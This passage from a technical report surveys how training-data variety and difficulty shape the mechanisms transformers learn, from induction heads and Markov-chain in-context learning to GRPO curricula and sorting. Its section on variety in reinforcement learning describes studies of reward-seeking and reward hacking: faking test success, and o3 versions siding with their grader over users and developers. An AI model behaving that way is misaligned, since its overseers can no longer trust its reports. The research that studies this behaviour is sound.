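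The theorem covers only one gradient step per matrix, so Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, updating all its parameters together over many steps. The task had one trigger and gaps of up to 40. More varied gaps again improved accuracy and reduced the positional errors, but the change was more gradual. The direction of the effect therefore seems to hold beyond the simplified network, although the exact threshold may not.

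Variety is especially effective in this set-up because the network treats every position as a separate symbol. It learns "9 to 5" and "11 to 6" as unrelated facts, and its weights cannot express the general rule "go to the middle". If the encoding let the network learn halving as a single operation, every gap would strengthen that operation, just as every gap strengthens the induction head. More variety might then do little to weaken the shortcut. Kawata and colleagues leave other ways of encoding position to future work. Trainers could also include sequences with unequal gaps, which would make the positional shortcut wrong in training, not just slow to learn.

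### Storing the tasks or learning the rule

Variety can also decide whether a network stores the tasks it has seen or learns a method for new ones. Researchers study this choice through in-context learning, where a model works out a rule from examples in its input without changing its parameters. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to estimate linear relationships from examples. Networks trained on few relationships behaved as if no others existed. When training included more than a certain number, the networks could also estimate new ones.

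*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives a more detailed account for sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In the experiments, each chain has ten states, and the researchers draw K chains before training begins, so K measures the variety in the data. Every training sequence comes from one of these chains, and a two-layer transformer has to predict each next state.

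The network can use two kinds of statistic from the sequence so far, and it can use each in two ways:

| Strategy | Statistic | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | The same frequencies |
| 2-Gen | Which state follows which | What usually followed the current state |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Stored probabilities of the training chain that fits best |
| 2-Mem | Which state follows which | Stored probabilities of the training chain that fits best |

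The strategies that use stored chains predict better on the training distribution, because recognising a familiar chain takes less evidence than estimating an unknown one. Suppose there are only two training chains, each with states A and B. One repeats its current state 90% of the time, and the other switches 90% of the time. After the sequence A A A B, a network that has stored both chains calculates that the repeating chain is nine times as likely as the switching one, and gives B an 82% chance of coming next. A network that only counts transitions has no transitions from B to count, so it has to guess.

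On a new chain, the stored probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose the sequence repeats A A A A B over and over. Each round contains three repeats and two switches, which multiplies the odds of the repeating chain over the switching chain by nine. After many rounds, the network that stored the chains relies almost entirely on the repeating chain and predicts that B will follow B with about 90% probability. The counting network correctly predicts A, because A has followed every B so far.

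Gibson and colleagues call these stored-chain strategies memorisation. In this report's terms, they are closer to a shortcut, because the network does well on new sequences from the training chains and fails only on other chains.

### Two thresholds for variety

Soon after training starts, the network follows 1-Gen, whatever the value of K. Its later course depends on two thresholds, K₁* and K₂*:

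- With fewer than K₁* chains, it moves to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. It never learns 2-Gen.
- With between K₁* and K₂* chains, it switches abruptly to 2-Gen, which works on new chains. If training continues long enough, it drifts to 2-Mem and loses this ability.
- With more than K₂* chains, it switches to 2-Gen and appears to stay there.

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold, K₁*, by which strategy the network learns first. The 2-Gen strategy relies on an induction head, which looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and collects what followed them. With more than K₁* chains, the induction head takes the same time to form regardless of how many there are. With fewer, the network stores the chains before the induction head forms.

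The upper threshold, K₂*, comes from a limit on storage. Below it, the network eventually stops using 2-Gen, but the delay grows roughly like 1/(K₂* − K)² as K approaches the threshold, so halving the distance makes the general strategy last about four times as long. Further analysis suggested that above K₂* the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve any of the chains. No experiment can show that a strategy lasts forever, so Gibson and colleagues present the permanence of 2-Gen as a hypothesis. In their explanation, K₂* depends on how much the relevant parts of the network can represent, so a network that can store more tasks would need more varied data for the general rule to last.

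Between the two thresholds, the mechanism a network uses depends on how long it trains as well as on the variety in its data. Further training can replace the general rule with stored answers, because the stored answers have a lower loss on the training chains. A test halfway through training would therefore find a general rule that a test at the end might no longer find. The mechanism also changed during training in graph connectivity, where the link-counting part grew early and then shrank.

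### When more variety produced a shortcut

It would be easy to conclude that more variety always makes the intended method more likely. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found the opposite in an arithmetic task. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on problems such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

with one to five steps. The network had to give the final answer directly, without writing down the intermediate results. All arithmetic was modulo 23, which means that numbers wrap around after 22, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

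When the equations in the training data always appeared in the order of the calculation, the network learned to compute step by step. It solved every problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had never trained on more than five. When the order of the equations varied in training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, even though the training data included problems of that length.

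Lin and colleagues checked the fixed-order network's internal computation with activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from another input to test whether this affects the answer. They changed the numbers in the first two steps. When this changed the second step's result, patching later steps also affected the answer. When the result stayed the same, the effect faded from the third step onwards. The later steps must therefore have used the intermediate result rather than the original numbers.

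Another test restricted how far back each token could attend. When the researchers limited attention to six tokens, the length of one step, the network could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once attention could reach into the previous step. One would expect both results if each step uses the result of the one before.

The network trained on varied order seems to have relied on chaining the numbers together. In the example above, it could compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 without working out a or b. This gives the right answer because a is never subtracted. If the second equation were b = 3 − a, the right answer would be 3 − 8 + 4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23, but the same chain would still give 9. The table shows the network's accuracy in percent by the number of equations that subtract a variable, for test problems whose equations appear in the order of the calculation.

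| Steps | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

On five-step problems, accuracy fell to chance once two or more equations subtracted a variable. The fixed-order network's accuracy barely changed with the number of such equations, even on seven-step problems.

The chaining rule often gave wrong answers in training, yet the network did not learn the full method. Each equation after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so only about 32% of five-step problems contained no such subtraction. Averaged over problems of two to five steps, the share was about half. The network did more than chain numbers, since it solved all the two-step problems, including those that subtract a variable. It seems to have learned to solve short problems properly and to fall back on chaining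 for longer ones.

### What the variety leaves unchanged

The copying and arithmetic results are consistent, because the two kinds of variety disrupt different mechanisms. Varying the gaps in the copying task weakens the positional shortcut but doesn't change what the induction head has to do. Varying the order of the equations makes the intended stepwise method harder to learn, because a variable no longer always comes from the previous equation and the model has to find the right equation first. The chaining rule, which is the shortcut here, stays almost unchanged and just as useful, since 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 has the same value in any order.

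In the same experiments, varying the names of variables helped. In early trials, each problem template appeared with only one set of names, and the network struggled with new problems, even ones that used a familiar template with different names. Lin and colleagues therefore used two sets of names for each template. Names do not affect the correct calculation, so varying them penalises only a network that relies on particular names.

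Whether the fixed-order network learned an algorithm depends on how one defines the task. It computes each step correctly for problems in the standard order. But Lin and colleagues point out that it never has to keep track of variables, because the variable it needs is always the previous result, and they count this as a shortcut too. If shuffled equations are valid inputs, always using the previous result is a shortcut even though the network computes step by step.

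Lin and colleagues also tested four language models from 2024, telling them to answer three-step problems directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when no equation subtracted a variable to about 30% when two did. The order of the equations mattered much less. GPT-4o also did better on nine-step problems without such equations than on three-step problems with two. This is consistent with chaining, but the researchers did not examine the models' internal computations. Huang and colleagues' later results on proofs show that the failure is not a general limit on reasoning without written steps.

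### Variety in reinforcement learning

In the copying task, variety favours the mechanism that gains from every example, which may not be the one the trainers want. This matters especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a language model when an automatic check accepts its final answer. The training covers many environments, which are types of task with their own checks, such as coding exercises or mathematics problems. A strategy that works in every environment gets training signal from all of them, while a trick that works in only one gets it from that one alone.

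One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers writing code that merely fakes success on its tests, expects the grader to notice, and solves the problem properly instead. In training, such a model can look the same as one that simply does the task, but the two may behave differently when there is no grader to satisfy.

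*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to trace misaligned traits to their causes so that developers can address those causes directly.

An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. The idea resembles the max-sum ratio. If the number of environments doubles and the total amount of training stays the same, each local trick gets about half as much practice, while a strategy common to all the environments gets as much as before. The post's mathematical model divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and direct attempts,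 which don't. Both kinds can eventually earn full reward and improve with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. In simulations, adding environments made reward-seeking more common if it started out more skilled on average and its skill carried over at least as well as that of direct attempts. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant, roughly following a power law.

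The result depends heavily on those two conditions. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at doing a task directly does nothing to improve reward-seeking attempts at it. One reader objected that drives specific to a situation may make the best strategies there easier to find and learn. Another noted that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should strengthen such useful general skills too, so the argument gives no reason to expect reward-seeking in particular unless it has an advantage that those skills lack.

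The evidence for the underlying selection process is better than the evidence for the effect of variety. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. In a small simulation of reinforcement learning with the same reward function throughout, traits correlated with high-quality actions became more common, and traits correlated with poor actions became rarer. The simulation varied the strength of the correlation and how common the trait was at the start, but not the number of environments.

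Evidence from language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. Both experiments compare models with more and less reinforcement learning. Testing the prediction about variety would require holding the amount of training constant and changing only the number of environments.

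## How easy examples make a step-by-step method learnable

A network can fail to learn the intended method even when no shortcut competes with it. If every training example takes many steps, as in Wang and colleagues' chains of rearrangements, a procedure that gets most of the steps right still ends in the wrong answer, so training doesn't strengthen its correct parts. Easy examples help because a partly correct procedure can solve some of them.

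### Parity with a few easy inputs

Parity is the task of telling whether the number of 1s in an input is odd. It becomes harder when only a few positions count and the network has to find out which. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) studied this version in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, using dense inputs, where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and sparse inputs, where 1s are rare. Most of their experiments used inputs of 100 bits, five of which counted, and each bit of a sparse input had a 1% chance of being 1.

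We can work out how much a single 1 reveals in each case.

| Type of input | Chance of "odd" if a bit that counts is 1 | Chance of "odd" if a bit that doesn't count is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 50% | 50% |
| Sparse | 96% | 5% |

In dense inputs, a single bit gives no information about the answer, and neither do any four of the five bits that count, so a network that has found only four of them still does no better than chance. A typical sparse input contains about one 1, so its answer shows almost directly whether the position of that 1 counts.

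But sparse inputs alone would not be enough to learn parity. The rule "odd if any of the five bits is 1" is right on 99.9% of sparse inputs but only 53% of dense ones. The network can learn from sparse inputs which positions matter, but it needs dense ones to learn what to do when several of those bits are 1.

Abbe and colleagues compared two training schedules for the same data. The curriculum, a schedule that puts easier examples first, used only the sparse inputs in an initial phase and all the data afterwards. The standard schedule mixed all the data from the start. They proved that, for inputs of d bits, the curriculum learns the task in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. If fewer than one input in d⁴ is sparse, the standard schedule needs at least on the order of d² steps, because the sparse inputs barely affect the average gradient. This lower bound assumes some random noise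 in every gradient and at least six positions that affect the answer. The proof for the curriculum assumes that the network's two layers are trained one after the other.

In experiments with a deeper network and ordinary training, the curriculum reduced the number of examples needed by the most when 1% of the inputs were sparse. When half were sparse, it slowed training. Order therefore seems to matter mainly when easy examples are so rare that random batches hardly contain any. The curriculum also helped less with more complex targets. When the target combined a parity of five bits with a parity of six others, the curriculum helped the network learn only the five-bit part.

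### Two chains and a single reward

Every example in the parity task comes with the right answer, but in RLVR the model has to produce a right answer itself before training can strengthen whatever led to it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) analyses which training examples make this possible.

In their task, the input lists the links of two separate one-way chains of n nodes each, followed by a start node on one of them. The model writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if that end is on the start node's chain, and 0 otherwise. Unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the task in a single pass for every n, so the model has to write down intermediate nodes.

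The most efficient method is to follow the chain one node at a time. But the reward depends only on the final node, so a model gets the same reward if it moves back and forth along the right chain before reaching the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues constructed weights that implement each method, which means the reward alone does not determine which one the model learns.

A simplified calculation shows why the distance to the end matters. Suppose the model moves to the next node with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If the start is m steps from the end, the expected reward is (1 + 0.7ᵐ)/2. The table shows how much the expected reward rises if the probability of a correct step increases from 0.70 to 0.71.

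| Steps to the end | Expected reward | Gain from the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.007 |
| 14 | 0.503 | 0.0007 |
| 50 | 0.50000001 | 0.00000001 |

At 50 steps, half of all attempts earn the reward, almost regardless of whether the model follows the chain, so training has no usable signal for improving the individual step.

### Simplicity mass

Ran-Milo and colleagues measure the supply of easy examples by the simplicity mass. Let Q(k) be the probability that an example starts at the k-th node of its chain. The s-simplicity mass is

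Q(n − s) + Q(n − s + 1) + … + Q(n − 1)

which is the share of examples that start at most s steps from the end. For example, if the chains have 12 nodes and the 11 possible starts are equally likely, the 4-simplicity mass is 4/11, or about 36%.

They proved two theorems about training, where a is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1:

- Suppose a share c of the examples start within a fixed distance s of the end, and any others start more than a × n steps away. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), every step the model writes goes forward with probability at least 1 − ε, wherever on the chain it starts.
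- Suppose no example starts within a × n steps of the end. For any training time below ε²·exp(κn), where κ is a positive constant that does not depend on n, the model's behaviour stays within ε of what it was at the start, measured by the total variation distance between the probabilities of the sequences it writes.

Doubling the chain length thus quadruples the training time in the first case but squares the exponential factor in the second. The first theorem excludes examples of intermediate difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this exclusion is only a by-product of the proof, and in their experiments training also succeeded with those examples included.

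The proofs cover a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. The model can write only nodes, and never the same node twice in a row. At the start, it is slightly more likely to go forward than backward, and it sometimes switches chains. These starting biases represent what a language model has learned before reinforcement learning. Training follows the exact average gradient and changes only the attention weights, which initially treat all nodes alike. In experiments without most of these simplifications, one-layer transformers trained on chains of 12 nodes still solved 99.3% of the test problems, and 94.2% by following the chain directly.

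The proof relies heavily on the symmetry between nodes. Because of this symmetry, the model has only three numbers to learn, which control how likely it is to go forward, go backward or switch chains, so whatever it learns near the end of a chain applies everywhere else. Easy examples alone are therefore enough in this task. In one experiment, a model trained only on problems that started at most four steps from the end solved every test problem of up to 11 steps.

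### Easy problems for language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested whether the same holds for language models by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on shuffled lists of equations in 15 variables. Every variable is 0 or 1 and depends on up to two others, and the model has to find the value of one variable. The number of steps is the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to that variable. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. The table gives percent accuracy on 15-step problems for this model and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

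| Steps in the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6 | 98.6 |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 96.8 | – |
| 13, 14 and 15 | 52.9 | – |

The answer is either 0 or 1, so a score of 52.9% is close to guessing. Training on the same problems used in the test barely helped, while training on problems of at most 10 steps worked well.

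Mixing in easier problems also makes the data more varied. The last two rows separate the effect of easiness from that of variety by comparing training sets that both have three levels of difficulty and the same share of 15-step problems. Only the set with shorter problems worked. A similar comparison used a much smaller transformer that had already trained on written solutions with up to ten arithmetic operations. It solved 80% of 20-operation problems after further training on problems with 10, 13, 17 and 20 operations, but only 48% after training on problems with 17 to 20. These scores are lenient because they count a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts is right. Ten-operation problems were easy for this model only because its earlier training had covered them.

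Ran-Milo and colleagues report that language models trained only on very simple examples also failed to generalise to the hard ones. They do not explain why this result differs from the one on the chain task. One possible reason is that a language model can solve very short problems in ways that don't extend to longer ones, such as answering without writing any steps, whereas the one-layer transformer has hardly any alternatives to following links.

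When the successful Qwen model solved problems with a single chain of dependencies, it usually seems to have traced the chain back from the target variable to a known value and then computed forwards. Ran-Milo and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify 100 of the Qwen model's correct solutions to these problems, and 98 used this method.

### Which problems produce a training signal

Most of these experiments with language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and training makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

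advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 2.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem.

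A mixed set of problems therefore forms a kind of automatic curriculum. The model starts learning from each problem when it first solves it and stops once it solves it every time. This may be why Ran-Milo and colleagues did not need to put the easy problems first.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) directly compares problems of different difficulty. It samples eight answers to each problem from the model before training, and classes the problem as easy if all eight are right, hard if none is, and medium otherwise. The training problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table gives each model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

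| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |
| Full set | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

The third row probably combines easy and medium problems. The paper calls this group "medium", but for this comparison it defines the group as every problem solved at least once, while another definition in its appendix leaves out the easy ones. In a separate comparison that explicitly combined easy and medium problems, they also beat the full set. The paper attributes this to overly hard problems diluting the useful signal.

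However, the lead over the full set is only 0.5 to 1 point. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has just 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by 0.67 points, which is more than the lead for two of the three models. Still, leaving out the hard problems did no visible harm, and for the two Qwen models, training on hard problems alone was much worse than training on the full set.

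### Lucky answers on hard problems

Individual hard problems differed widely in their effect, which these averages don't show. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each group. Before training, the model scored 64.0% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. After training on a single problem, it scored 65.0% to 68.6% if the problem was easy, 64.6% to 72.0% if it was medium, and 48.0% to 71.4% if it was hard.

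The model never solved three of the ten hard problems during training, and these changed its MATH-500 score very little. It learned to answer the other seven, but only four of them raised the score, and three lowered it. A high reward on a hard problem therefore doesn't reliably show that the model has learned anything useful.

One harmful case was a geometry problem whose answer is 40. In one attempt, the model wrote only this number and got the full reward because the check covered only the final answer. When right answers are rare, each has a large advantage, so training strongly reinforces whatever the model did in that attempt, which in this case was to skip the reasoning. Over 58 training steps, the average length of its responses fell from 511 tokens to 46. Most of this drop came in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell. The model's score on MATH-500 eventually fell from 65% to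 48%.

Other problems look hard because their answer key is wrong. One asks for the total cost of pills taken over 14 days, but the key gives the cost of a single day, $41. The model correctly calculated $574 and got no reward. Only an attempt that mistakenly gave the daily cost could have earned one.

Developers face similar difficulties when they train general-purpose models. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering training problems by success rate and repeating the filter with the current model between major stages. When progress stalled, the developers could usually trace the stall to problems that were too easy, problems that were effectively impossible within the number of attempts allowed, or flaws in the data or checks that made a shortcut easier than genuine reasoning.

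### Why supervised learning is different

Examples that are too hard do harm differently in supervised learning and in RLVR. In Ye and colleagues' supervised graph task, connected pairs beyond the network's reach strengthen the link-counting shortcut. In RLVR, the harm comes from problems that the model occasionally gets right for the wrong reasons. With GRPO, a problem that the model never solves wastes computation but doesn't reward a shortcut. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* confirmed this with 190 problems, each of which the model had solved in either all or none of 512 sampled attempts. The advantages vanished, and the only remaining influence on the model was the usual penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

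This difference affects how to choose training data. For graph connectivity, the limit on difficulty stays the same throughout training. In RLVR, filtering once at the start would also remove problems that could become useful as the model improves.

### Problems that improve slowly

A few right answers do not always lead to fast learning. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. After training, Qwen2.5-0.5B still solved 30% of these problems less than 10% of the time, even though it had sometimes solved them during training. It improved steadily on 26%.

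Chen and colleagues first tested whether the model saw too few right answers. They gave each group exactly one right attempt and seven wrong ones, for both kinds of problem. They also tried groups of 64 attempts and direct training on correct solutions, but none of these changes closed the gap. The right answers to the stubborn problems often came with incoherent or wrong reasoning. The gradients from these answers also had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on those problems did not carry over.

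Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment and found that models do improve on these problems, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. The list of "unlearnable" problems also changed with the way the training runs were combined. From the same 292 candidates, the original selection rule picked 74 problems when applied across five runs, and a different way of combining the runs picked 228. The difference in gradient similarity between easy and "unlearnable" problems was partly due to measurement, because hard problems provide fewer right answers from which to estimate a gradient. Using equal numbers of right answers reduced the difference but did not remove it.

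When Chakma and colleagues labelled problems as hard based on 8 to 16 attempts each and then repeated the measurement, only 63% to 73% of the problems on either list were on both. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all of eight attempts. The hard group in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* therefore probably mixes problems that the model can sometimes solve with others that it practically never can, which may be one reason why the effects of hard problems varied so much.

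### When hard problems help

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained models on a tenth of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 39 points, compared with 35 for a random tenth and 8 for the easiest tenth.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as hard. Pikus and colleagues ranked problems by the model's success rate, and even the hardest tenth of a grade-school set contains many problems that a capable model sometimes solves. When Qwen3-14B trained on the hardest tenth, its attempts at a problem included both right and wrong answers in about 30% of training steps, compared with 8% for the easiest tenth. Many of these "hard" problems would therefore have counted as medium in the comparison above. Both results support training on problems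 that the model solves some of the time.

Problems that the model never solves can also help if researchers change their form. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts and turned each into easier versions with the same answer: a choice between four values, a choice between ten, and a version with part of the answer filled in. The model still had to write out the full value, not just the letter of an option. With four options, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

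Training began with the four-option version of each problem and moved to the next version once at least half of the model's attempts were right, ending with the original problem. On problems the models originally could not solve, accuracy rose by 10 points for Qwen3-4B and 9 points for Llama-3.2-3B. The models also improved on problem sets they had not trained on, so memorised answers cannot explain all of the gain.

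Performance on new problem sets improved only when training combined several formats. A single easier format was not enough, possibly because multiple-choice questions make lucky answers much more common, which could have reinforced guessing. The curriculum also needed fewer samples than a fixed mixture of the formats.

Another way to make a hard problem easier is to reverse it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* rewrote hard problems to give the answer and ask for one of the numbers in the original question. After training on the rewritten problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged about 37 on the five benchmarks, compared with 32 after training on the originals.

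### Learning one skill at a time

Easy examples are most useful if each stage of training builds on the one before. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that such a sequence works for searching a hidden tree. The model sees only the nodes it visits and earns a reward only if it finds a goal at the end of one of the branches. The attempt ends in failure if the model tries the same branch twice.

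On trees with a single level of branches, the model learns to back up from a dead end and to avoid branches it has already tried. On trees with two levels, it also learns to back up from a node once all the branches below it have failed. Together these skills amount to depth-first search, and the model succeeds on deeper trees without further training. The proof uses a transformer with two attention mechanisms, one to track earlier moves and the other to detect failures, and sets most of their other weights to zero in advance.

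*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives a more general condition under which a curriculum needs exponentially fewer samples than learning the full task directly. Each stage must need only about a root of the number of samples that direct learning needs. If direct learning takes a million samples and each of six stages takes the sixth root of that, which is ten, the curriculum takes 60 in total. The hard part is finding stages that are this much easier and still lead to the full task.

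Such stages are easy to find in chains and trees, because short examples use the same steps as long ones. Ordinary mathematics problems don't form such a series. When Chen, He and Zhao tried a curriculum on their stubborn problems, the model's reasoning on them did not noticeably improve. This may be because, as their gradient measurements suggest, the easier problems had too little in common with the hard ones to serve as earlier stages.

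## When the same training data produce different mechanisms

In the experiments so far, changing the data often changed the mechanism. Kawata and colleagues put this strongly, writing that the training distribution "directly selects the model's algorithm". But in their analysis all weights start at zero, so chance doesn't affect the outcome. With the usual random starting weights, two networks can learn different mechanisms from identical data.

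### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from 1 up to a maximum such as 128 or 256. The network writes out the numbers from smallest to largest, so at each step it has to find the next larger number in the list. Each layer has one attention head, and the network gets no information about positions. A single layer would be enough for this task.

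The networks trained on the same lists, about 246 million, in the same order, and learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly. Only their starting weights differed. Gatmiry and colleagues then disabled, or ablated, the second attention layer and tested each network again. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, while the others got almost none right. Disabling the first attention layer made every network fail.

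The networks that need only the first attention layer have a one-stage solution, and those that need both layers have a two-stage solution. The two kinds of network performed similarly on new lists of 16 numbers, but the accuracy of one-stage networks fell on longer lists. Two-stage networks remained almost perfect even on lists containing every number up to the maximum.

In a one-stage network, attention spreads over the next larger number and a few just above it, and later processing picks out the right one. In a two-stage network, the first layer seems to supply a rough upper limit for the next number, and the second layer searches between the current number and that limit. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a number they chose. The second layer's attention then usually peaked between the current number and the chosen one. As they chose larger numbers,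 the peak moved up and then levelled off.

### Why close numbers separate the two solutions

The gap at each step is the difference between the current number and the next larger one in the list. Longer lists drawn from the same range, such as 1 to 256, have smaller gaps on average.

| Length of list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
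| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

One-stage networks fail when many small gaps occur together, as in a shuffled run of consecutive numbers. An isolated small gap can't be the problem, because a list of 16 contains about one gap of 1 on average, and one-stage networks sort such lists without trouble. Among networks trained on lists of 32, the one-stage ones got 89% of the steps right on a run of 32 consecutive numbers, and the two-stage ones got all of them right. The chance of drawing such a list in training is about 1 in 10³⁹, so a network can fail on it without affecting its training loss.

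Two-stage networks do better because their layers handle different gap sizes. With the second attention layer disabled, most of them still got every step with a gap of 1 right, so the first layer can handle close numbers by itself. At larger gaps, the output depends mainly on the second layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues redirected that layer's attention to a different number, the network nearly always output that number. Redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the output had almost no effect once the gap reached 20.

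Neither solution is strictly algorithmic in this report's sense. One-stage networks can't sort a shuffled run of 16 consecutive numbers, even though it is a valid input of the trained length. Two-stage networks can, but both kinds fail abruptly when a gap exceeds some limit, which is usually higher for two-stage networks. The two-stage solution generalises to longer lists because its remaining errors are on large gaps, which become rarer as lists grow.

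Whether one-stage networks fail also depends on the architecture. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, networks sorted long lists correctly whichever solution they had learned, and even one-layer networks did so.

### Steering the result with the starting weights

Gatmiry and colleagues varied the relative scale of the two layers' starting weights, where scale is the standard deviation around zero. They trained 100 networks in each condition on lists of 16 numbers up to 128.

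| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

Changing the scale of one layer's starting weights by 20% to 30% determined the mechanism in every run, with no change to the data. The suggested explanation is that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes useful, reducing the loss doesn't require the second layer to contribute. Changing the scale of both layers together had a less regular effect. Very small scales produced each solution in about half the runs, and very large ones produced almost only one-stage networks.

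Network size and task difficulty also affected which mechanism the networks learned. For numbers up to 256, every network was two-stage when its token vectors had 32 entries, and none was when they had 80. Raising the largest number from 64 to 512 took the networks from nearly all one-stage to mostly two-stage.

When Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of a range of list lengths from 4 to 64, the share of two-stage networks still varied with the length, though it did not simply rise or fall. List length also affected how well each solution worked. With training lists shorter than 16, some two-stage networks did poorly on long lists. With training lists of 64, where small gaps are common, even one-stage networks could sort a run of consecutive numbers, so the data can improve how well a mechanism works without changing the mechanism.

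### When the smaller solution generalises better

Networks sometimes do better when they don't use all their layers. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to output only the smallest number in a list, one-stage networks did better than two-stage networks on longer lists.

The lists in this task could contain repeated numbers. Two-stage networks tended to fail when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. One-stage networks handled those lists better but had more trouble with repeated numbers, possibly because attention adds up over copies. If the second-smallest number appears n times, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if its score exceeds theirs by more than log n, which is about 4.6 for 100 copies.

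The results were less clear-cut in a third task, paying out a sum by always taking the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, but many fell between the two types. To predict how a network will behave on longer inputs, one therefore has to know how many layers it uses, which inputs it gets wrong, and whether those inputs become more common as length increases.

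### Simplicity bias

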